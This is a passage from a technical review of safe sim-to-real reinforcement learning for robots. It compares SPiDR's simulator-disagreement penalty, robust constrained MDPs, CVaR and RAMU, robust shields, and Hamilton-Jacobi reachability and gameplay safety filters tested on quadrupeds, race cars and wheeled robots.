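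*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) derives a similar bound for a policy that estimates which environment it is in. The bound assumes that the training ranges include the real robot and that the policy meets the limit in every training environment separately. Under these assumptions, averaging across environments does no harm, and the cost can exceed $d$ only by an amount proportional to the error of the estimate.

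### A penalty for disagreement

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) adds a penalty to the cost during training. If the penalty is at least as large as the second term of the bound, a policy whose cost in simulation stays within $d$ with the penalty included also stays within $d$ on the real robot, provided that some policy can meet this stricter limit. This is the paper's safety theorem, and it follows directly from the bound. A penalty of $\gamma L D_W$ per step would be enough. The penalty that As and colleagues use is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which makes training more cautious than the bound requires.

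Since nobody knows the true discrepancy in advance, the algorithm replaces it with something the simulators can supply. At each training step, it computes the next state in $n$ other randomly drawn simulators, all starting from the same state and action, and adds up the variance of every component:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),\qquad \tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

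For a robot whose state is only its position, $v$ is zero if four simulators all predict 0.10 m. If they predict 0.06, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.14 m, $v$ is 0.00085, and with $\lambda=100$ the step incurs an extra penalty of 0.085. The policy learns to avoid states and actions where the simulators' predictions differ. This helps with the averaging problem. Slippery and non-slippery robots respond differently to hard braking, so the policy is now penalized for braking hard on any of them.

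The theorem applies only if $\lambda v$ exceeds the true surcharge. A proof by As and colleagues shows that a suitable $\lambda$ achieves this, but it relies on strong assumptions. Because the penalty depends on a variance, reducing the spread to a tenth reduces the penalty to a hundredth, so the proof has to assume that the spread never falls below some minimum. It also assumes that the real motion is statistically close to the mixture of simulated ones, which fails if the real robot does something that every simulator gives zero probability.

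The proof also depends on the number of possible states. For 1,000 states, eight simulators and 95 per cent confidence, just one of its corrections for the small sample is more than thirty times the greatest possible distance between two states, which makes the bound useless. A real robot has a continuum of states. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that earlier bounds for domain randomization similarly rely on a finite set of actions, whereas most robots have continuous ones.

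In their slides, As and colleagues call the disagreement "a good heuristic", which is fair. They checked it in six simulated tasks, using a second, altered simulator in place of the real robot. The penalty exceeded the measured gap in cost in all six, though only narrowly for a walking humanoid.

### An effect missing from every simulator

A penalty on disagreement between simulators misses any error that all the simulators share. For example, if an engineer randomizes only the robot's mass and friction limits the braking, every simulator predicts the same stopping distance, because that distance does not depend on mass. On a real floor with half the simulated friction, the robot needs twice that distance, but the disagreement is still zero, so the penalty is zero for every value of $\lambda$.

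SPiDR still handled effects missing from the training simulator better than this suggests. In one of the six tasks, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a simple model that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it with a model that included them. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the limit. In each of the other tasks, the test also changed at least one parameter that training had held fixed, such as friction for a running quadruped. SPiDR met every limit in those tasks, while plain randomization met none.

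A likely reason is that disagreement grows with forceful actions. As and colleagues measured this for a cart that swings up a pole, and found that disagreement also peaked near the unstable upright position. Tyres slip mainly under hard acceleration and steering, so a policy that avoids forceful actions also avoids much of the slip missing from its simulators. Avoiding forceful actions would not help if the simulators lacked an effect that occurs in gentle motion, such as a slowly walking robot sliding on a wet patch.

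### Tests on a race car and a quadruped

On hardware, As and colleagues tested policies in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal past three obstacles. Its cost was its kinetic energy whenever it hit an obstacle, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. The Go1 had to follow speed commands, and each step cost 1 if any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can collide with each other.

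On both machines, plain domain randomization stayed within the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. SPiDR stayed within the limit on both machines. The Go1 result was the same with another learning algorithm. The researchers trained each kind of policy five times from different random starting points, so one lucky policy is unlikely to explain the difference.

The extra caution did little harm to task performance. On the Go1, both methods lost about the same amount of reward between simulation and hardware. The race car scored better with SPiDR, because the plain policy drove faster and often overshot the goal. A test of task performance alone would therefore have missed the Go1's violations. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, warns that robot arms may likewise keep placing objects accurately while breaking their force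 limits.

As and colleagues also tried RAMU, a method for robust safe learning, on the Go1. It followed the commands in only $12\pm4.8$ per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of them. RAMU had trained on a single simulated robot with its default settings, and As and colleagues believe this lack of randomization is the main reason it fell. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that randomization helps the robot walk at all than that the penalty helps. The two methods could also be combined.

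In simulation, the team varied the number of simulators in the disagreement estimate from 1 to 128 on three tasks. With eight or more, the cost stayed within budget on all three. With up to 32, training took only slightly longer than with plain randomization. At $n=1$ the method is the same as plain randomization, because the variance is zero.

The hardware results are somewhat better than an engineer should expect elsewhere, for two reasons. Joint encoders and motion capture gave the robots accurate states, so perception errors had little effect. As and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ partly by testing on the real machines. They started with a value that made the penalty about as large as the cost, then lowered it on the robot until the real cost approached the budget. They report that the first, most cautious policy was already safe and that the later trials served to improve performance.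 An engineer with a worse simulator cannot be sure that the same starting value is high enough.

Tangri and Calliess (2026, *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*) re-tested SPiDR on three simulated tasks, again with an altered simulator as the target. SPiDR stayed within the safety limit on all three but earned less reward than their own method, which checks each policy against data from the target before deployment. The rule of thumb gave starting values for $\lambda$ of 7, 0.66 and 120, but after trial runs in the target environments they settled on 0.1, 0.1 and 5. With $\lambda = 120$, no policy could meet the penalized budget.

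These results support the method, but they also show that the useful $\lambda$ can be far from a value chosen without target data. The ranges in the re-test were also favourable, since they contained all the target's values for the parameter that SPiDR randomized. Tangri and Calliess point out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and doesn't certify a particular policy on a particular robot.

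### Where simulation-trained constraints held, and what else the teams did

Randomized training can be enough when the real conditions lie within the ranges used in training. For example, the running quadruped of He and colleagues transferred well to ordinary floors but not to an oiled tarp.

Other teams checked their policies more thoroughly before using hardware. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes controllers for a quadrotor and a cart that balances a pole. The team used statistical tests in simulation to find the region of states in which each learned controller operates safely, and ran on hardware only controllers that had passed such a test or had a mathematical certificate. The verified controllers transferred to both machines, even under disturbances. After comparing them with policies from early in training,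 the team concluded that a large safe region is essential for transfer. A large region probably helps because the robot can stray somewhat from its predicted path and still be safe.

Testing in a second simulator can reveal part of the gap between simulation and hardware before the first flight. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports 100 test trajectories in a more detailed simulator with separate flight-control software. The deepest intrusion into an obstacle's boundary averaged 0.1 mm in the training simulator and 18.8 mm in the second one, with a worst case of 97.1 mm. The real quadrotor then flew a tenth of the test cases and had no intrusions. Its constraint cost was 0.836, much closer to the second simulator's 0.863 than to the training simulator's 0.669. The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles during training to allow for such errors.

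Some transfers that look zero-shot also rely on earlier hardware runs. The final policies in *HuMBLE* (2026) needed no training on hardware, but the team had to run policies on the robots to find out what to randomize. Their walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid moved the ankles too stiffly when they first put it on the robot, so they added rough ground to the training, which exposed the policy to more ankle angles and impacts. For another humanoid, Atlas R1, they randomized joint friction because its ankle linkage tended to stick.

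System identification uses measurements from the robot more directly, by fitting the simulator's parameters to them. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), a simulated robot with default motor parameters gradually falls over, although the real robot walks. With fitted parameters, the simulated robot walks much like the real one. A constraint on falling enforced in the default simulator could therefore have ruled out behaviour that was safe on the hardware.

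The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends identifying the important dynamics first for tasks that need precision, then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty. If a few sliding tests put the friction between 0.45 and 0.55, training doesn't need to cover everything from 0.2 to 1.2. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) treats this as a choice in which engineers decide how many of their limited hardware runs to use for measuring the robot and how much uncertainty to leave to randomization.

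### How wide the ranges should be

Randomization ranges can be too narrow to cover the real robot, or so wide that the policy becomes overly conservative. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three widths for the same humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with the reference ranges and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed, so widening the ranges too far can worsen performance on just one part of the task.

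*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) found a similar pattern in a legged robot with a 15 kg payload. Under a policy that was trained on wide randomization ranges and inferred the current conditions during walking, the robot kept its balance, but it adopted a more cautious posture, followed commands less accurately and used more power. This may be acceptable if the main goal is to prevent falls, but it also means that a policy can satisfy a constraint by doing less of the task.

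Widening the randomization range doesn't necessarily improve safety either. As and colleagues widened the throttle range of the simulated race car in steps, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and plain randomization violated the limit in the test simulator every time. No throttle setting reproduces the missing tyre forces. Each step also added both slow and fast cars, and when the budget is averaged, low costs on the slow cars can offset high costs on the fast ones.

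The shape of the distribution also matters. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a standard routine that draws static and sliding friction independently, then lowers the sliding value to the static one whenever it is higher. If both have the same range, the two values end up equal in half of the draws. A wheel on such a surface does not lose grip when it begins to slide, so half of the training would omit the sudden loss of grip that makes a skid hard to control. The team changed the routine to avoid this. They also found that randomizing the motor gains brought no clear benefit on the real bicycle. Policies scored about the same in simulation with and without randomization, so the simulated scores gave little indication of whether it would help on the trail.

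Engineers can let the training program set the width of the randomization ranges. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), the ranges start at zero width and grow by a hundredth of their final width whenever a robot completes an episode without falling and follows its speed command closely enough. Otherwise they shrink by the same amount. If the policy keeps failing at 60 per cent of the final width, training never covers the full ranges listed in the configuration, and an engineer who relies on that list will overestimate what the robot can handle. *Physical AI* notes that automatic methods adjust only the parameters someone chose to randomize.

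The test for widening could include the cost limit, so that the ranges grow only if the policy stays within that limit on simulated robots at the edge of the current range. In the invented example, the program would check the slippery robots separately, find a cost of 100, and stop widening the ranges until the policy stayed within the limit on those robots.

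## Does training for worst-case costs make constraints transfer?

Averaging lets low costs on most simulated robots hide a high cost on a few. A robust constrained Markov decision process (robust CMDP) rules this out by requiring the policy to meet the cost limit on every model in a chosen uncertainty set $\mathcal P$:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P} J_P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P} C_P(\pi)\le d$$

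$J_P$ and $C_P$ are the expected total reward and cost when the robot moves as model $P$ predicts. If the real robot matches any model in the set, its expected cost stays within the budget.

Suppose a delivery robot may work on carpet or on polished tile, with a budget of 25:

| Policy | Reward on carpet | Reward on tile | Cost on carpet | Cost on tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80 | 100 | 10 | 40 |
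| Slow | 50 | 60 | 5 | 20 |

With half the simulated robots on each floor, the fast policy has an average cost of 25, so domain randomization would select it. The robust CMDP rejects the fast policy because its cost on tile is 40, and selects the slow policy.

Carpet is the worst model for reward here because it slows the robot down, and tile is the worst for cost because the robot slides on it, so training has to search for two worst models. Suppose a program instead subtracts half a point for each unit of cost and looks for the single model with the lowest combined score. The fast policy scores 75 on carpet and 80 on tile, so the program picks carpet and misses the cost of 40 on tile. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, give this mismatch as a reason standard robust methods do not work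 with constraints.

### A separate set for each state and action

The problem is a minimax problem: for each candidate policy, training has to find the worst model, and any change to the policy can change which model that is. Researchers usually simplify it by giving each state and action its own set of possible outcomes, all close to the simulator's prediction. A backup can then compute the worst-case cost one step at a time:

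$$V(s)\leftarrow c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V(s')],\qquad a=\pi(s)$$

Ganguly and colleagues note that without such structure, even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem.

The simplification also allows combinations that cannot occur. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) explains that the simplification allows a worst model to be chosen independently for every state and action. A payload of unknown weight could then be heavy whenever the robot brakes and light whenever someone shoves the robot. A real payload's weight stays the same, so the policy gives up reward to guard against an impossible combination.

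### Methods with guarantees

The usual way to train under a cost limit is a primal-dual method, which turns the limit into a penalty and raises the penalty while the policy exceeds the limit. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended this method to uncertainty sets. In an ordinary CMDP, under mild conditions, the best penalized score equals the best constrained one, a property called strong duality. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that robust CMDPs can lack strong duality.

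Their example has two states, which we can picture as a workbench, where the robot earns reward, and a charger, which it must visit often enough. An attempt to reach the charger succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The highest probability is worst for reward, and the lowest is worst for the constraint. No fixed penalty makes the right policy uniquely optimal. With a low penalty, the robot does best by never leaving the workbench. With a high one, it does best by always trying to leave, which gives up more reward than the constraint requires.

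Ma and colleagues calculate a gap of 21/22 between the scores for the penalized and constrained problems, but they require a discounted total of 1 from charger visits, and no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. With a reachable requirement of 1/9, the same model gives 1.727 for the penalized problem and 1.700 for the constrained one. A gap remains, but it is under 2 per cent in this example.

The paper's algorithm doesn't use a penalty. If the policy breaks a limit, the next update lowers the worst-case cost. Otherwise, it raises the worst-case reward. The guarantee still allows some violation, and allows more as the uncertainty set widens, so it is weaker when engineers know less about their robot.

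Ganguly and colleagues' method can guarantee no constraint violations, provided the best policy stays within the limit by a margin the engineers know. On four small benchmark tasks, it took 49 to 177 seconds, compared with 191 to 620 seconds for an earlier method from *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024). These guarantees assume a finite number of states and an accurate worst-case evaluation, and neither assumption holds for a walking robot.

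### Adversaries and risk measures

For larger problems, engineers can approximate the worst case by training a second network, an adversary, to disturb the robot in whatever way raises its cost. Another option is a risk measure, which gives bad outcomes more weight than an average does. The most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes:

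$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_u\Big\{u+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-u,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The policy that costs 5 on 90 per cent of the simulated robots and 100 on the slippery 10 per cent has an average cost of 14.5. At $\alpha=0.5$, slippery robots make up a fifth of the worst half, so the CVaR is $0.2\times100+0.8\times5=24$, which is within a budget of 25. At $\alpha=0.9$, the worst 10 per cent are all slippery robots, so the CVaR is 100. Engineers can also apply CVaR to repeated runs of a single simulated robot, which limits the cost of unlucky runs but doesn't cover errors in the model.

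*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents RAMU, which As and colleagues later used as a baseline on the Go1. RAMU applies a risk measure to uncertainty about the model, using data collected in one ordinary simulator. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, it makes five altered copies of $s'$ by scaling each component of the change up or down by up to 20 per cent. It then estimates the future cost from each copy and takes a weighted average. With the paper's settings, the highest cost gets 46 per cent of the weight and the lowest gets 6 per cent. For reward, the lowest estimate gets the most weight.

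They prove that this is equivalent to optimizing against the worst reweighting of the assumed models, so no adversary is needed. The table gives their results for five simulated tasks with altered physics.

| Training method | Tests within the cost limit | Reward relative to standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 |
| RAMU, equal weights | 74% | 1.05 |
| RAMU, more weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 |
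| Domain randomization, same parameter as the test | 76% | 1.14 |
| Domain randomization, a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 |
| Adversary controlling 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 |

Most of RAMU's improvement came from the altered copies, since weighting them equally already raised the share of safe tests from 51 to 74 per cent. Stronger pessimism improved safety further. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) trains against worst-case models, and its policies stayed safe in 87 per cent of tests, though they earned slightly less reward than RAMU's.

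The altered copies affect only the critic's estimates, and the simulated robot never has to keep walking from one of them. This may be why the RAMU policy usually fell on the real Go1.

### Transfer to an environment with unknown dynamics

Earlier work on safe transfer guaranteed safety only if the new environment kept the safety-related dynamics of the old one. A change in friction breaks that assumption. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) instead assumes that the new dynamics lie somewhere in a bounded set that is unknown during training.

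The theorem shows that a policy that meets its cost limit under all dynamics within a large enough distance $\delta$ of the training environment also meets the limit under every dynamics in the new environment's set. The two environments must share the same actions, the new cost limit must be no stricter than the original, and the robot must be able to translate its new observations into the old ones without losing safety-relevant information. The theorem does not establish how large $\delta$ has to be, or whether any policy is safe over that range.

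In practice, Zubia and colleagues disturb the robot's actions during training and hope this covers enough of the range. They first train a "guide" that moves around safely without a task. A "student" then learns the task in the new environment. Once the student incurs a cost, the guide takes over for the rest of the run.

They tested the guides on a small simulated robot with 64 combinations of mass and friction, each ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times its original value. The table shows the expected cost under the worst combination for guides trained with random action noise.

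| Noise weight | One hazard (budget 5) | Five hazards (budget 8) | Eight hazards, eight vases (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 96 | 859 |

The noise brought the worst-case cost within budget only in the first task. In the second, it cut that cost by almost 90% but left it at eleven times the budget. A noise weight of 0.29 worked well in the first two tasks but made the third worse. Zubia and colleagues caution that they trained too few guides to compare noise weights.

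A safe guide did not always keep its student safe either. In the first task, the guide with a weight of 0.29 kept its own cost within budget everywhere, but under the worst dynamics, one type of student had almost three times the cost early in training of a student that learned without a guide. In the five-hazard task, however, a student with such a guide had almost no violations from the start, with a heavy robot on a slippery floor. All of these tests were run in simulation.

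### Robust shields for discrete models

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to a safety filter, called a shield. The shield works on models with a finite number of safety-relevant states. The method samples each action in each state repeatedly and computes a confidence interval for the probability of every outcome. The shield starts with a permitted probability of failure, such as 5 per cent, and allows a choice of action only if the robot's probability of failure stays within what remains of that allowance, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

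If an action never led to failure in 10 samples, a 95 per cent interval for its failure probability reaches 31 per cent, so the shield would block it. After 1,000 samples without failure, the interval ends at 0.4 per cent, and the shield would allow it. A shield that used the observed frequency would set the risk to zero in both cases.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe under the learned model, and that the shield allows the best safe policies under some conditions. In three simulated environments, including a version of Pacman, the robust shields met the required safety probability, while shields based on observed frequencies often missed it when samples were few. Some robust shields could not be built when there were too few samples.

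The experiments used up to 20,000 samples for each state and action, all from a simulator, so the resulting guarantee does not cover the sim-to-real gap. The same limit applies to a threshold calibrated on simulated falls.

### Five hundred trials on a wheeled robot

He, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest hardware test of a risk-constrained policy in this group, reported in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They trained the policy on a simulated TurtleBot3 to reach goals among eight cylinders. Each step within 0.5 m of an obstacle cost 1, and the constraint limited the CVaR of a run's total cost at $\alpha=0.9$. They then ran the policy on a different robot, a four-wheeled Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory with the same layout.

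| Measure | Simulation | 500 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

He and colleagues take the steady safety rate as evidence that the policy kept its safety margins, but the robot collided in about 40 trials. The safety rate is the share of states that pass a check. For each state, software computes which commands the policy could give if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, then simulates nine of those commands for a single control step. A run has about 90 states, and most are harmless even when the run ends in a collision. For example, if 8 per cent of runs score 91.0 per cent and the rest score 99.9 per cent, the overall rate is still 99.2 per cent. The check also uses a simple motion model, so it can miss the actuator delays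 that He and colleagues name as one cause of the lower success rate.

The steady safety rate does show that the policy's commands remained insensitive to small sensor errors. But the collision rate measures the constraint better, and it rose almost fivefold, although the simulated rate varied considerably between training runs. He and colleagues do not report the CVaR of the real costs, so it is unknown whether the policy stayed within its limit on the Jackal.

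In simulation, they compared their policy with six others that used the same basic learning algorithm and network design. Two of these also constrained CVaR and collided in 12 and 24 per cent of runs, while a policy with a limit on average cost collided in 4 per cent. The advantage of their policy therefore comes from its particular method, not from a CVaR constraint alone. The Jackal trials show that their policy can usually reach its goal on a robot it was not trained on. But they give no Jackal figures for any other policy, so the trials do not show that the CVaR constraint helped theirs transfer.

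### Too cautious, or too hard to train?

A common objection is that worst-case training produces timid robots. Zubia and colleagues point out that doing nothing is often safe under any dynamics, and they had to reward their guides for moving. The robust shields also earned less reward when samples were scarce.

But caution can also improve performance. When He and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in simulation, so that the constraint focused on the worst tenth of runs, the success rate rose from 86.0 to 98.3 per cent. A collision ends the run, so avoiding obstacles also helps the robot reach its goal. RAMU likewise earned more reward than standard training once the physics changed. Caution probably reduces performance most where the robot can earn more reward by working close to a limit, such as by driving fast or gripping hard.

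The objection about training is stronger. As and colleagues describe robust safe methods as provably safe but difficult to scale, and the strict guarantees above rely on small, finite models. Approximations are much easier to train. RAMU needs only a small change to the critic's training. He and colleagues trained their policy on a laptop, but they kept its network very small so that they could verify it afterwards. The constraint they trained on covers unlucky runs in one simulator, which is weaker than a limit for every model in a set.

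*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, suggests that the size of the mismatch matters more than either objection. It tested 17 robust methods, including RAMU and SPiDR, under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, so one meant for changed dynamics still has to be tested on the particular changes an engineer expects.

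## Do safe sets from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability hold on real robots?

Even a robust cost limit allows some failures, but from any state in a Hamilton-Jacobi safe set, the robot can avoid failure entirely under any disturbance within a set bound. The disturbance represents anything the motion model leaves out, such as a push, a heavier payload or an error in the simulated motors. If the sim-to-real gap stays within that bound, the safe set computed in simulation also holds on the real robot.

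### The safety game

The method treats safety as a game. The robot picks actions $a$ that keep its worst future margin as large as possible, and an opponent picks disturbances $w$, of size at most $\bar w$, that make it as small as possible. For a margin $\ell(s)$ and a motion model $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,w_t)$, the value of a state becomes

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w_0,w_1,\dots}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(s_t)$$

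and the safe set is still the set where $V(s)\ge 0$. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the equation that links each state to the next. As a backup, it reads

$$V(s)\leftarrow\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a\min_{|w|\le\bar w}V\big(f(s,a,w)\big)\Big\}$$

The computer starts with $V=\ell$ and repeats the backup until the values stop changing. The opponent moves second, so it can react to the robot's action. This assumption is cautious, since a real gust of wind does not depend on the robot's commands.

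Suppose a single number $s$ describes a robot's balance: how many centimetres its weight has shifted from the middle of its feet. The shift grows by half at every step, as with a toppling pole, and the robot can correct it by up to 2 cm per step:

$$s_{t+1}=1.5\,s_t+a_t+w_t,\qquad |a_t|\le 2$$

The robot falls if the shift exceeds 6 cm. With no disturbance, the first backup rules out states beyond 5.33 cm, because even a full correction leaves them past 6 cm at the next step. The second rules out states beyond 4.89 cm, and the boundary settles at 4 cm. With a disturbance, it settles closer in:

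| Disturbance bound, cm per step | Safe set |
|---|---|
| 0 | Within 4 cm of the middle |
| 0.5 | Within 3 cm |
| 1 | Within 2 cm |
| 1.5 | Empty |

At a bound of 1.5 cm, the opponent can topple even a perfectly balanced robot.

The guarantee holds only if $V$ is solved exactly and the model, with some disturbance inside the bound, can reproduce every movement of the real robot. The robot must also start inside the safe set, and its filter must have the correct state and act in time. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that enlarging both the failure set and the disturbance bound can compensate for moderate errors in the estimated state.

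### Too many variables for a grid

An exact solution stores $V$ on a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. With 100 values per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, so grids are limited to five or six variables. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an accurate model needs 12 variables for a drone and 30 to 50 for a legged robot. Their four-legged robots have 36: the position and orientation of the torso, twelve joint angles, and the speeds of all of these.

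Engineers can make the problem small enough to solve on a grid by simplifying the robot. A common choice for a four-legged robot is the unicycle model, a point with a position and a heading that moves forward and turns on command. A grid handles its three variables easily, but the real robot does not follow the point exactly, and this tracking error can be larger on hardware than in simulation. If the body strays up to 5 cm from the point's path in simulation, engineers can enlarge every obstacle by 5 cm to compensate. If it then strays 12 cm on a real carpet, the robot can still hit a table leg that the filter treats as avoided. The unicycle model also does not represent falling, so its safe set does not account for balance.

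*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) compared a reachability filter and a barrier-function filter, both based on the unicycle model, with a filter that simulates the whole body. In simulation, a Unitree Go2 had to walk among objects such as phones and cables without touching them. The two unicycle-based filters greatly reduced violations in the planned footsteps, but the robot still touched more obstacles than it did with the whole-body filter. Checking only the planned footsteps would have missed much of this difference.

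The alternative is to keep the full model and approximate $V$ with a neural network. This gives up the guarantee, because the robot can leave the safe set if the network scores even one unsafe state as safe. For a simulated pendulum with two state variables, Oh and colleagues trained a network whose safe set nearly matched the grid solution. No grid solution exists for a robot with 36 state variables, so nobody can measure the network's error this way.

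### Training against an adversary

Training also needs the worst disturbance at each step, and no program can try every push on a 36-variable robot. A second network, the adversary, therefore learns to find harmful pushes. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) trained a fallback policy and an adversary against each other. They tested the method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the optimum numerically and compare the learned policy with it.

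Before allowing an action, the ISAACS filter computes a region containing every state the robot could reach under the fallback policy with any permitted disturbance, and checks that the whole region is safe. This restores a guarantee for disturbances within the bound, even if the adversary did not find the worst case. But the region is larger than necessary, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the filter intervened five times as often as an exact reachability filter.

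Their own gameplay filter replaces the region with a single simulated match. Starting from the robot's current state, a physics simulator applies the task policy's action and then hands control to the fallback policy, while the adversary pushes on the torso. If the simulated robot settles into a stable, low stance within three seconds without falling, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the real robot switches to the fallback policy.

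The match has to end in a stable stance because a robot that is still upright after three seconds may already be toppling. When the team shortened the match to 10 steps (a tenth of a second) in simulation, the filter intervened more often but still prevented every fall. A version that only required the robot not to fall during the match led to more falls than no filter when matches were short.

A fall in simulation proves that allowing the action would let some permitted push topple the simulated robot. Staying upright is much weaker evidence that the action is safe, because the adversary may have missed an attack that would have toppled the robot.

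### Tugs and uneven ground

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on two real four-legged robots, a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and a Unitree Go2. Training took place on flat ground, with an adversary that could push anywhere on the torso with up to 50 N. In the trials, the robot either walked while a person pulled it with a rope or crossed an area with a 15-degree slope and foam mounds up to 15 cm high. The task policy was a simple hand-written gait. The table gives the number of runs without a fall.

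| Hardware trial | Gameplay filter | Filter based on a critic's score | Task policy alone | Manufacturer's controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S40, tugs | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |
| S40, uneven ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Not tested |
| Go2, tugs | 8 of 10 | Not tested | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With ten runs each, the difference between 7 and 4 could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives $p\approx0.37$), while the result on uneven ground is harder to dismiss ($p\approx0.03$). The measured forces are more informative. In the S40's three failed runs with the gameplay filter, the force peaked at 52.7 N or more, above the 50 N bound. With the critic-based filter, the robot fell in one run where the force peaked at only 40 N. Nguyen and colleagues treat the comparison as rough because nobody can repeat a hand-pulled tug exactly.

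In the Go2 trials, the filter turned a gait that always fell into one about as robust as the manufacturer's own controller, which fell only under forces of 94 N or more. The trials do not show that the filter would improve a good controller. The filter also slowed the S40, which took 41 seconds on average to cross the uneven ground when it succeeded, compared with 16 without a filter.

Adversarial training itself made a clear difference on hardware. When pulled from four ranges of angles, the S40 withstood 100 to 150 N under the adversarially trained policy and 43 to 72 N under a similar policy trained with domain randomization. Nguyen and colleagues explain that as the number of ways to push grows, random pushes become exponentially less likely to include the worst one. A simple controller that held the low stance did better than either policy, at 140 to 174 N, which supports ending a match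 at that stance.

The gameplay filter did much worse in a simulated stress test, where the team trained a new adversary specifically against the finished filter, still with at most 50 N. The robot avoided a fall in only 3 per cent of 1,000 games, compared with 84 to 89 per cent under random forces. The original adversary had therefore missed many effective attacks, and the filter's safe set did not hold against every permitted push even in the simulator. A person with a rope is probably a harder test than random forces but an easier one than an adversary trained against one particular filter.

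The gameplay and critic-based filters did about equally well under random forces in simulation, so results in simulation did not predict the gap between them on the S40. The gap may arise because critics lose accuracy on hardware, while the gameplay filter starts each match from the robot's current state and uses the same fallback policy that the robot would run.

Training two networks against each other can also make them oscillate without settling. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) updates the adversary faster than the robot's policy so that the adversary can keep up, and updates the critic in a way that accounts for how both players will respond. Training provably converges to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. At such a point, no small change to the adversary makes it more harmful, but a very different attack still might do more harm.

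A person tugged a physical Go2 from various angles for 25 seconds. The MAGICS policy, trained against forces of at most 50 N, kept the robot upright through a peak above 120 N, while a policy trained with ISAACS failed at a peak below 120 N. Each policy was tested only once, with force applied by hand, so this is weak evidence for ranking them. The Go2's built-in controller withstood a peak of 135 N in the gameplay filter trials, so ordinary controllers can also handle 120 N.

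### Intervening earlier

If the network overestimates the margin slightly, a switching filter hands control to the fallback policy too late. The robust Q-CBF filter of Oh and colleagues intervenes earlier by using $V$ as a barrier function. It enforces the discrete barrier condition against the worst disturbance:

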